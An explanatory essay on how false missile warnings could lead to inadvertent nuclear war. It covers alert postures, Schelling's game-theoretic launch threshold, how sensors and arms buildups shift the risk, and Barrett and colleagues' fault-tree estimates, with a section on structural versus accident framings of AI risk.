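# Arms buildups, alert postures and the risk of catastrophe by accident

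## The question and the terms it needs

An inadvertent war begins because a government wrongly believes that another has attacked it or is about to. The idea comes mainly from the study of nuclear weapons, and planners have worried about it since the United States began to deploy intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. The United States and Russia watch for each other's launches with satellites and radars, and both keep missiles ready to fire if those sensors report an attack. These warning systems sometimes give false warnings. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time among the causes. No false warning has yet set off a nuclear weapon. Analysts disagree about why, and about whether to improve the sensors and procedures or to reduce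 the hostility, the arsenals and the readiness to fire. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have a similar argument about accidents with AI systems.

Suppose a faulty chip makes a British officer's screen report a missile rising from France. She suspects the software, calls a colleague and then calls Paris. The two countries have no quarrel that would explain an attack, and Britain loses nothing if the check takes an hour. Now suppose the same chip fails in a country whose neighbour has been threatening it for two weeks. The neighbour's missiles could arrive in fifteen minutes and could destroy the country's own missiles in their silos. Its president has to decide, on the same false data, whether to fire those missiles before they are destroyed.

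The chip's failure mattered, because without it the president would have had nothing to decide that night. The claim that the danger depends more on rivalry, weapons and readiness than on the malfunction therefore needs to be clarified before anyone can test it.

### From fault to war

Six links connect a malfunction to a war. A fault in a machine or a person produces a warning. Someone with authority believes the warning, or at least cannot dismiss it. The time to decide runs out before anyone disproves it. The leaders order a response, and the other side, now actually under attack, retaliates.

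Barrett and colleagues describe three stages in the American procedure for assessing a missile warning. When one sensor system reports a possible launch, operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second system corroborates the report, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. NORAD calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense, only when it has high confidence in the threat. Most alarms go no further than the first stage. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year. It held two Threat Assessment Conferences on false alarms in each of three of those years and none in the other four.

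Decision time is the interval before what Barrett and colleagues call the "use-it-or-lose-it point", after which an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated reply. It is at most half an hour for a missile from another continent, and can be effectively zero for one fired from a submarine close to the coast.

Belief is harder to observe than the other links. A government may raise the alert of its forces because it intends to fire, wants to deter or coerce its opponent, or fears a first strike and wants more of its weapons to survive. Carnegie (2026), a think tank's study of nuclear crises, gives this as a reason outsiders find nuclear intentions hard to judge. Soviet leaders, for example, raised the alert of their missile forces in the Far East for several days in March 1969, during border clashes with China. A false warning adds to whatever leaders already believe about such moves.

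### Accidents, mistakes and postures

Officials sort the dangers by what went wrong. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes an American review of nuclear systems as aimed at "accidental, mistaken, or unauthorized use". In an accidental launch or detonation, a weapon fires or explodes without an order because of a technical or handling failure. In an unauthorised one, somebody without the authority to use the weapon uses it anyway. In an inadvertent war, the leaders do give the order and the controls on the weapons work as they should, but the leaders have misunderstood the situation, so better controls would not help.

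Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a framework from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, draws the lines differently, grouping false alarms with technical malfunctions under "accidental use". He objects to the usual split between intentional and inadvertent use because a launch in response to a false alarm is both deliberate and mistaken. The point is fair, and his grouping may be more useful to an engineer looking for the source of the error. For the question of rivalry, though, the division that Barrett and colleagues use is more helpful because it keeps in view the leaders' decision, which hostility can influence in a way that it cannot influence a computer chip.

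A country's alert posture includes how much evidence its leaders need before they may fire. Three options recur in the literature, and their names have caused much confusion.

| Posture | What has to happen before firing | Soviet term |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report an attack; in the model of Barrett and colleagues, one type of sensor is enough | *vstrechnyy udar* |
| Launch under attack | In that model, satellites and radars both report an attack; in Soviet usage, the first warheads have exploded | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* |
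| Ride-out | The country absorbs the attack and retaliates with what survives | *otvetnyy udar* |

Launch under attack screens out more false alarms than launch on warning but leaves leaders less time to decide, because waiting for a second type of sensor takes minutes. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries rely on launch under attack in calm periods and switch to launch on warning in a crisis. Other American usage is looser. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental archive of declassified documents, notes that during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Critics of either option call it "hair-trigger alert".

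The Soviet meaning differs even more. Pavel Podvig of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. According to Khromov, leaders could order a launch under attack only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the country never relied on launch on warning. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that after an alarm the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but did not order one, and the General Staff would then wait for detonations. If that account is right, a sensor error alone could not have caused a launch under normal Soviet procedure. However, the system technically permitted launch on warning, and Russian doctrine since 2020 has listed reliable data on a ballistic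 missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use. Podvig suspects that this wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

### What made the slope steep

The best-known argument for looking past the malfunction comes from writing about AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts had sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it for bad ends. Both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, so the obvious remedy is a more careful engineer or a better-guarded system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add the "structure" of the situation, meaning the incentives and environment in which people act, because in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where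 it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Other engineers in their position would have faced the same pressures. In other cases nothing fails, as with the railways that some historians hold partly responsible for the First World War.

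The avalanche comparison assumes that there are many possible triggers. On a busy slope somebody will sooner or later set off the snow, so keeping one careless skier away achieves little. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay that draws on the same work, says explicitly that many people might start the avalanche and that prevention would have to stop them all. Where triggers are rare, or where one alert person can reliably catch them, it makes more sense to concentrate on the trigger. The American figures offer some support for both views, with scores of low-level alarms a year but very few serious ones. In the standard account of the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, one duty officer's behaviour was decisive in stopping it.

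Some later papers treat structural risk as a separate class. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, lists "structural risks" alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It uses the term only for harms that a change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety would not have prevented, and notes that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. *How are AI agents used* (2026) keeps a similar list and judges the structural risks of AI agents to be mostly theoretical so far.

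*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues instead that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular disaster. The choice affects what counts as evidence. An observer who treats structural risks as a separate class can report that none have appeared yet, while one who treats structure as a perspective can already point to structural causes of the 2018 Uber crash. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, leans toward the perspective view when he treats accidents and misuse as "proximate" risks shaped by a larger social and technical system. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly called the interaction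 of many AI systems more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of its own.

People also disagree about the word "accident". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger complained that the word makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable and so absolves people who knew of the danger and went ahead. He argued that "misuse" fits no better, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world; people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Several readers defended "accident". John Wentworth said that he associates industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as though no one was at fault. Steven Byrnes noted that the US presidential commission on the accident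 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger later added that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as the only options, and Byrnes agreed with him on that.

The law draws finer distinctions, which a comment beneath *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* sets out as a scale: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (something the person could not have been expected to foresee). A nuclear war that grew out of a false alarm would hardly count as an accident on that scale. The National Security Archive describes a study from around 1960 in which White House planners already judged it "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false warning, and governments that later adopted prompt launch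 options knew that warnings could be false. "Recklessness" seems closer, although defenders of those options would reply that governments accepted the risk to deter a deliberate attack.

### Three meanings of "depends more on"

Someone who says the danger depends more on rivalry than on the malfunction may mean that rivalry is the necessary factor, that differences in rivalry explain why some cases are more dangerous than others, or that rivalry is easier to change. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

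Necessity gives no ranking. *The causal pie model*, which brings a method from epidemiology to biology, uses the example of a household lamp. The lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Remove any one and the light goes out, so each is fully responsible and the system contains "500% causality". Inadvertent war has the same form. Barrett and colleagues join its conditions with AND gates, which means that all of them must hold together, and so they multiply. In simplified form:

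rate of inadvertent war = false warnings per year × chance that leaders believe one × chance that nobody disproves it in time × chance that they then order a launch

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If any one of these chances is zero, their product is zero. A crisis may not be one of the necessary conditions. Barrett and colleagues run their model once assuming that leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, and once assuming that they might also believe one in calm times.

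Causes of risk can be ranked by how much of the variation between cases they account for. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious false warnings reach leaders once or twice a year everywhere, while the chance that leaders act on one ranges from one in a million between friendly states to one in a hundred between hostile states in a crisis. The annual risk then ranges from one in a million to one in fifty. Of that 20,000-fold difference, the warnings account for a factor of two and everything after them for a factor of 10,000. The inputs that Barrett and colleagues chose imply a similar pattern, with roughly half of the average estimated risk falling in crises, which take up less than two thousandths of the time. They assumed in their model that leaders accept weaker evidence in a crisis, so this result is not a measurement.

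The answer also depends on which cases are studied. Hostility was present in nearly all the false alarms in Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, so it can explain little of why one alarm differed from another. The quality of a sensor or the judgement of an officer will seem to matter more. And because no false alarm has ended in a nuclear launch, the final outcome does not vary, and a researcher can only compare how far each alarm progressed toward a launch.

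Factors can also be ranked by how hard they are to reduce. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides the path to extinction into stages, with a layer of defence at each. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) shows that when the total is a product, halving any factor halves the whole, so a cut from 50 per cent to 25 is worth as much as a cut from 0.02 per cent to 0.01. The ranking therefore depends on how much money, diplomacy or military risk each halving requires. A person could accept that hostility explains most of the variation between cases and still spend the budget on a second type of sensor, because nobody knows how to halve hostility with comparable resources or risk.

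The arithmetic assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged. Rivalry weakens that assumption because it can change several factors at once, though it is not one of them. A crisis makes an attack more believable and may lead leaders to require less evidence of one. Wan adds that a heightened alert can couple warning and response systems more tightly, leaving less slack to stop a fault from spreading. If a crisis tripled the number of false warnings, the chance that leaders believe one and the chance that time runs out, the risk would rise twenty-sevenfold, but an analyst who examined each factor separately would see only a threefold increase in each.

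## Why a rival's weapons make leaders act on an uncertain warning

A president who receives a false warning has to judge the rival's intentions as well as the sensor's reliability, while the rival is trying to judge his intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, and included it in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either man may then fire in self-defence. Two nuclear powers face the same problem if striking first gives an advantage.

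In a simple game, Schelling found that such fears do not feed on each other between two calculating players, although intuition suggests they must. Each player gets 1 point for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has some chance, which both players know, of attacking against his own interest through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, both still do better by holding back, so fear does not raise either player's chance of attacking above 20 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, both attack immediately. Both switch to attacking once the chance passes 50 per cent, even if it does so for only one of them.

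A spiral does appear if the two men act from nerves, because each one's fear makes him more likely to fire and the other can see that. Schelling found a more rational version of this spiral in governments that depend on fallible warning systems. A government has to decide how much evidence to require before it fires. If it requires a lot, it may mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull, and if it requires very little, it may make the opposite mistake. When an attack seems more likely, a sensible government will usually settle for less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to settle for less evidence too.

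In this model, two equally dangerous countries with identical warning systems would do best to agree to have none, as long as neither prefers a successful surprise attack to peace. A more modest agreement to require stronger evidence before acting on a warning would be hard to enforce, because inspectors who can examine a radar still cannot see how long a president will wait to be sure.

### Accidents and decisions

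In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), an essay that discusses several novels about how a nuclear war might start, Schelling complained that it was easy to imagine accidents and much harder to trace how they would lead to war. He argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Governments therefore had to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. He thought it hard to see how a false alarm could start a full-scale war unless leaders believed they had to act quickly. If they lose nothing by striking an hour later, they can wait for better evidence.

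Schelling and Morton Halperin made a broader version of the claim in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) quotes their premise that military technology and military expectations were a main determinant of the likelihood of war: "We and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology." In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling warned again of technology that "puts a premium on haste in a crisis". He wrote that the worst confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow.

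In calm times, deterrence works if war looks worse than peace to the rival's leaders. After an alarm, they are comparing a war they start with a war they think is about to begin anyway, or has already begun. Schelling concluded that deterrence must keep a first strike from ever looking like the cautious choice.

### The launch threshold

Leaders who receive a warning can err by launching when nobody is attacking or by waiting when somebody is. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *C* the harm from launching if it is not, and *D* the extra loss from waiting if it is. *D* consists mainly of the weapons that the attack would destroy before the leaders could use them, and any further damage that those weapons might have prevented. It excludes the damage from missiles already in flight, which will land whatever the leaders do.

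Launching brings an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting brings an expected loss of *p* × *D*. Launching therefore looks better when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*)

Schelling stated this test as odds in a footnote. A player should attack when the odds that the other will attack exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In his game, attacking by mistake lowers a player's score from 1 to 0.5, and waiting by mistake lowers it from 0 to −0.5. Both losses are half a point, so the threshold is even odds, or 50 per cent, as he had found.

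The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *D*, so a buildup that doubled both would leave it unchanged. A rival's weapons can raise or lower that ratio. Weapons the rival could use to retaliate raise *C*, because they make starting a war by mistake more damaging. Weapons it could use to destroy missiles in their silos raise *D*. Many weapons do both, which Schelling saw as a dilemma because much of what makes an enemy afraid to attack also makes it afraid to wait.

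It is not obvious that *D* could ever come close to *C*. A mistaken launch would start a needless nuclear war, whereas waiting during a real attack would only worsen a war that had already begun. Leaders who care mainly about their own population should therefore have a very high threshold for launching. *D* looks large to leaders who believe that a prompt launch would destroy many of the attacker's remaining weapons, or that a disarmed country would have to surrender. *C* looks small to leaders who believe that their own strike, even if launched by mistake, would disarm the other side. These beliefs about what the weapons can do may be wrong.

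### What a better sensor does

In a hypothetical example, a sensor gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000 and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. In calm times, leaders put the chance of an attack in any given hour at 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million hours they should expect one attack and about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm has about a 0.01 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 per hour. Over 1,000 hours they should expect about one attack and one false alarm, so an alarm from the same sensor has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

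One country keeps its missiles in silos that its rival can destroy, so *D* is 1.5 times *C* and the country's threshold is 40 per cent. Another keeps most of its missiles on submarines, so *D* is a ninth of *C* and its threshold is 90 per cent. In the crisis, the first country fires on the alarm and the second waits. Engineers then make false alarms 100 times rarer.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real | Vulnerable force (threshold 40%) | Survivable force (threshold 90%) |
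|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, original sensor | about 0.01% | waits | waits |
| Crisis, original sensor | about 50% | fires | waits |
| Calm, better sensor | about 1% | waits | waits |
| Crisis, better sensor | about 99% | fires | fires |

The better sensor gives fewer alarms, but in a crisis leaders have good reason to believe each one, so even the country whose weapons could survive a first strike now fires in response to an alarm.

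The new sensor makes a mistaken launch less likely for the country with vulnerable missiles but more likely for the country with submarines. During one day of the crisis, the original sensor has about a 2.4 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, and the country with vulnerable missiles would fire on it. The new sensor cuts that chance to about 0.024 per cent. The country with submarines would never have fired on a single alarm from the original sensor but would fire on one from the new sensor, so its risk of a mistaken launch rises from zero to 0.024 per cent a day. It would keep waiting only if its forces were so secure that the harm from delay was less than about a hundredth of the harm from a mistaken war.

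In Schelling's model, a new warning system may produce fewer false alarms at any given sensitivity but still lead each side to choose a setting that makes a mistaken attack more likely.

The whole decision fits in one line. Leaders launch when

odds of an attack before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) > *C*/*D*

A crisis raises the first term, engineers improve the second, and the weapons on both sides largely determine the third. In the example, the crisis multiplies the first term by about 10,000, the new sensor multiplies the second by 100, and the change from vulnerable to survivable forces multiplies the third by 13.5. These multiples depend on the figures chosen for the example.

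Real leaders do not calculate this way, and they rarely know a sensor's true rate of false alarms. Officers who distrust a new system implicitly assume a higher rate than its designers claim, as happened in some Cold War false alarms. The example also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis. If they were more common, an alarm would be weaker evidence of an attack, and leaders who still used the rate from calmer times would trust it too much.

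### What each kind of buildup changes

A new weapon can change the threshold of the country that builds it as well as that of its rival.

| Buildup | Country that builds it | Its rival | Likely effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate missiles that target the rival's forces | *C* falls if leaders expect a mistaken strike to disarm the rival | *D* rises, and an attack seems more likely | Raises it |
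| Shorter flight times | *C* may fall, because surprise is easier | *D* rises, and leaders have less time to check an alarm | Raises it |
| Missile defence of cities | *C* falls, because retaliation would do less damage | *D* rises, because a weakened retaliation might not get through | Usually raises it |
| Missile defence of missile sites | *D* falls | *C* rises, and the builder has less reason to strike first | Lowers it |
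| Submarines that the rival cannot find | *D* falls | *C* rises, and the builder has less reason to strike first | Lowers it |

Schelling observed that accuracy matters little for a missile aimed at a large city, but that an error of two or three miles makes a great difference when the target is a missile under reinforced concrete. He concluded that the weapons that look most humane, because they strike only military targets, tempt their owner to strike first, while weapons that can only hurt people do not. He therefore welcomed missile submarines on both sides. He wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope it would fail.

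Missile defence is the hardest case to classify. Schelling thought it could preserve or destroy stability, depending on whether it protected missiles or cities better and how much better it worked against a force that a surprise attack had already disrupted. The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel note in a paper on defensive weapons that defences limit retaliation. In their model, peace depends on the fear of lasting conflict after an attack.

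Ford (2010), a former American diplomat, argued in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that forces on high alert are worrying only when warning times are very short and leaders have reasons to prefer a quick launch to waiting. He proposed to weaken those reasons with national missile defences and with command and communications systems that could survive an attack, so that riding out an attack would become a credible option. The case for survivable command systems is strong, because leaders will risk waiting only if they expect to be able to give orders afterwards. National missile defence is harder to justify. It may ease the pressure on the defended country's leaders, but the rival's leaders may conclude that the few missiles they had left after a first strike would never get through.

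Some forces become more dangerous the longer they stay ready. *Arms and Influence* gives the example of bombers that take off on a warning. They are safe in the air, but if they turn back, they land short of fuel, with tired crews, and are easier to destroy than before they left. Early designs for liquid-fuelled missiles had a similar weakness, since a fuelled missile could not stay ready for long. *D* then grows by the hour, and leaders may feel pressure to launch before the forces lose their readiness, even without new evidence. Solid-fuelled missiles largely removed this problem for the United States.

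Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that countries are also more likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear they could not retaliate after a first strike. If they are right, a rival's accurate missiles can make a country more willing to act on an uncertain warning and also make its warning and command systems less reliable.

The threshold also means that a country can gain by making its enemy feel safer. Schelling compared rival countries to two suspicious business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, or visibly weaken its own ability to attack by surprise.

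### The case for large and secure arsenals

If vulnerability is the problem, a country may be able to solve it by building up its forces. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst whose work influenced Schelling, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence "is not automatic" and would be harder to achieve in the 1960s than most people believed. He thought it a mistake to compare the size of the two sides' striking forces. Schelling, who developed the same idea, judged a country's strength by the force that would remain after an attack. By that measure, 200 bombers that are safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Wohlstetter did not think secure forces had to be launched quickly. As Ford recounts, he warned that a presumption of launching on warning would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake".

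Schelling worked out an example in which larger numbers make both sides safer. A country needs to have 100 missiles left after a first strike, and each missile that the enemy fires has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. At higher numbers, neither side has to panic when it falls a little behind, and neither can easily cheat its way to a lead big enough to disarm the other. Schelling called the example greatly simplified and too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races.

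His example depends on each missile carrying one warhead. In the 1970s both superpowers began deploying missiles that carried several, each able to hit a separate target. With ten warheads on every missile and the same even odds, about 240 missiles could do what had required 2,400. Two countries with 800 such missiles each would be in far more danger than two with 800 of the older kind, because either could disarm the other with less than a third of its force.

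Schelling also thought that a country with weapons to spare could more easily accept locks, double checks and cautious rules about when to respond. If weapons are scarce, somebody will object to every safety device because it might keep a weapon from firing when it is needed. He claimed only that a larger force can be safer, not that it always is.

*Meteors, Mischief, and War* distinguishes forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to accidental war. Even if bombers on constant airborne patrol have more accidents than bombers on the ground, the paper argues, they may reduce the danger of war, because a government that knows part of its force is safely in the air has less need to react to an ambiguous signal. The Soviet government, knowing this, could be calmer too. A country could thus have more malfunctions and a lower risk of war, although the crashes would bring dangers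 of their own.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was more confident than Wohlstetter and argued that nuclear deterrence is fairly easy to achieve. Gavin describes a similar view, that a few survivable weapons are enough because they can do so much damage. An opponent's extra missiles then hardly matter, and a government might even be pleased to see its rival waste money on them. On this view, *D* is small once a few submarines are at sea, and no realistic buildup can make it large again. The argument is persuasive if leaders want only to be able to retaliate. It is less persuasive if they also hope to limit the damage to their own country by destroying the enemy's weapons, because they then have a reason to act quickly even when their own forces are safe.

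Gavin also doubts the premise of the analysis, arguing that Schelling relied on a distorted picture of how earlier wars began and that politics usually matters more than the characteristics of weapons. His objection does not change how the threshold is derived, but it bears on how often leaders come near it. In the worked example, an alarm in calm times does not come close to either threshold, whichever weapons the country has.

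Some danger may encourage caution. Schelling wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes quarrelsome passengers sit still. Similarly, governments that fear an accidental war may avoid small conflicts that could grow into one. This argument applies mainly to decisions about entering a crisis, and is little reassurance once a crisis has begun.

Later formal work suggests that the effect of weapons depends on what each side knows. In Schelling's first game, both players knew the chance that the other would attack by mistake. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) compares complete information with "strategic risk", where the two sides have different information and so cannot be certain what the other will do. It distinguishes between a predatory motive for attack, which is the gain from surprising a peaceful opponent, and a pre-emptive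 motive, which is the fear that the opponent will strike first. The predatory motive corresponds roughly to a low *C* and the pre-emptive motive to a high *D*.

In the model, more weapons always make peace easier to sustain when both sides have complete information. Under strategic risk, larger stocks can make peace easier to sustain over one range and harder over another. Unequal strength can sometimes help sustain peace, though many people assume it is dangerous. The model treats weapons as a single stock, so it can't be used to rank submarines against silo-based missiles. It does show that more weapons reliably mean more deterrence only if each side knows more about the other than governments in a crisis usually do.

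The buildups most likely to turn a false warning into a war are those that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, especially accurate missiles with several warheads and short flight times. Hidden or well-protected weapons, and command systems that can survive an attack, make it easier for the side that has them to wait. A submarine can have both effects. It is hard to destroy, which makes it easier for its owner to wait, but if it carries accurate missiles and patrols close to the enemy's coast, it leaves the enemy's leaders almost no time to decide.

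Governments have had reasons to build the more dangerous kind anyway. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin and other distant allies against larger conventional armies, and Gavin points out that this promise was much harder to keep if it accepted that both sides were equally vulnerable. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" rather than to win the battle.

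## How alert posture and decision time change the odds of a mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They used a fault tree, a method engineers apply to nuclear power plants. The analyst starts from the disaster, works back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and estimates how often each event occurs. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees promise in using such methods on nuclear deterrence but also significant difficulties. The most obvious difficulty is that several events in this tree have never happened, so the estimates are rough. The tree is more useful for identifying which steps matter most and how much the risk depends on the minutes available and the rules for acting on a warning.

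### From alarm to launch

Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate. If an average of *x* alarms arrive each year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − exp(−*x*). If officers pass a fraction *p* of these alarms to the next level, that level receives an average of *x* × *p* alarms a year.

In calm times, a mistaken launch would require a false alarm to reach the last of NORAD's three conferences, or its Russian equivalent, and the president to decide to fire before anyone discovers the mistake. A nuclear terrorist attack that resembled the start of a missile strike could also start this process, but it adds little to the estimated total risk.

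In a crisis, a low-level alarm can also lead to a mistaken launch. Barrett and colleagues count such an alarm as serious if officers cannot explain it before decision time runs out, even though it came from only one type of sensor. They draw on Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert. Blair wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general estimate of how likely an attack was, and that any two of these justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, bad relations between the two countries would already lead intelligence to point toward an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

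| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD's totals for 1977–83 |
| Serious alarms | None in four years out of seven, two in the others | The same data |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm that reaches them in calm times | One in three on average | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
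| The same chance in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100%, one in two on average | No cases |

The alarm totals come from *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who obtained them from NORAD. Low-level alarms rose every year, but Marsh did not conclude that the system was getting worse, because the sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. In the six serious alarms, all between 1978 and 1980, NORAD's displays showed launches, but the sensor sites had detected none. Marsh thought that by 1985 NORAD would probably check its own equipment for a fault before calling a conference that serious. If she was right, the old figures overstate the later rate of serious alarms. NORAD stopped publishing these figures in the mid-1980s,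 so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates had not changed much.

The launch probabilities have much weaker support than the alarm data. No leader has launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching. They used a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, which gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* opportunities without the event. The estimate is therefore one in two before any opportunities and one in three after one. The formula is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it assigns the highest chance of launching to the situation we know least about.

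Barrett and colleagues then ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range.

| Estimated annual chance of a mistaken launch | Leaders might act on a false alarm at any time | Leaders would act on one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks. Over 50 years, an annual risk of 2 per cent would mean a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistaken launch, and a risk of 0.9 per cent would mean a 36 per cent chance. The historical record is too short to show which figure is closer to the truth. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the 37 years without such a launch between 1975 and 2012 are enough to reject only estimates above 8 per cent a year.

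### What a few minutes are worth

Marsh calculated how long a president would have to decide whether to launch before Soviet missiles arrived. A missile from a Soviet silo would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites would detect it after two minutes, and operators would need another half-minute to evaluate the signal. A radar would confirm it three to seven minutes later, and NORAD's commander would take half a minute to state his confidence in the warning. Sending and carrying out a launch order would take another three to six minutes, with the longer figure allowing for shock and confusion among the crews. That would leave the president 14 to 21 minutes to decide. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, he would have three minutes at best and possibly none.

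Barrett and colleagues assume that an unresolved alarm is as likely to be resolved in one minute as in the next. If *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time that officers need to resolve an alarm, then

share of alarms still unresolved when time runs out = exp(−*w*/*y*)

Suppose officers need two minutes on average to check an alarm. If they have ten minutes to decide, 0.7 per cent of alarms remain unresolved, but if they have five, the share rises to 8 per cent, about twelve times as many. Only the ratio of *w* to *y* matters, so engineers could achieve as much by halving the time it takes to check an alarm as diplomats could by doubling the time available.

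The most likely value of *y* in the model is 3.5 minutes. The table combines this value with the most likely decision times for a crisis, when both countries are assumed to rely on launch on warning.

| Country and apparent attack | Decision time | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| United States, missiles from Russian territory | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| United States, missiles from submarines | 3 minutes | 40% |
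| Russia, missiles from US territory | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Russia, missiles from submarines | almost none | nearly all |

At the average rate in the NORAD data, a three-week crisis would produce about eight low-level alarms in each country. If half of them looked like submarine launches, Russian officers would face about four alarms that they had no time to resolve, because American submarines might be close by. If all eight looked like launches from American soil, the officers would most likely resolve every one, even though the sensors were no more reliable.

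The formula probably overstates the benefit of long decision times. Barrett and colleagues say that its form comes more from mathematical reasoning than from data. Some alarms are harder to explain than others, and an alarm that officers still can't explain after ten minutes is likely to be one of the harder ones, so the eleventh minute may help less than the first.

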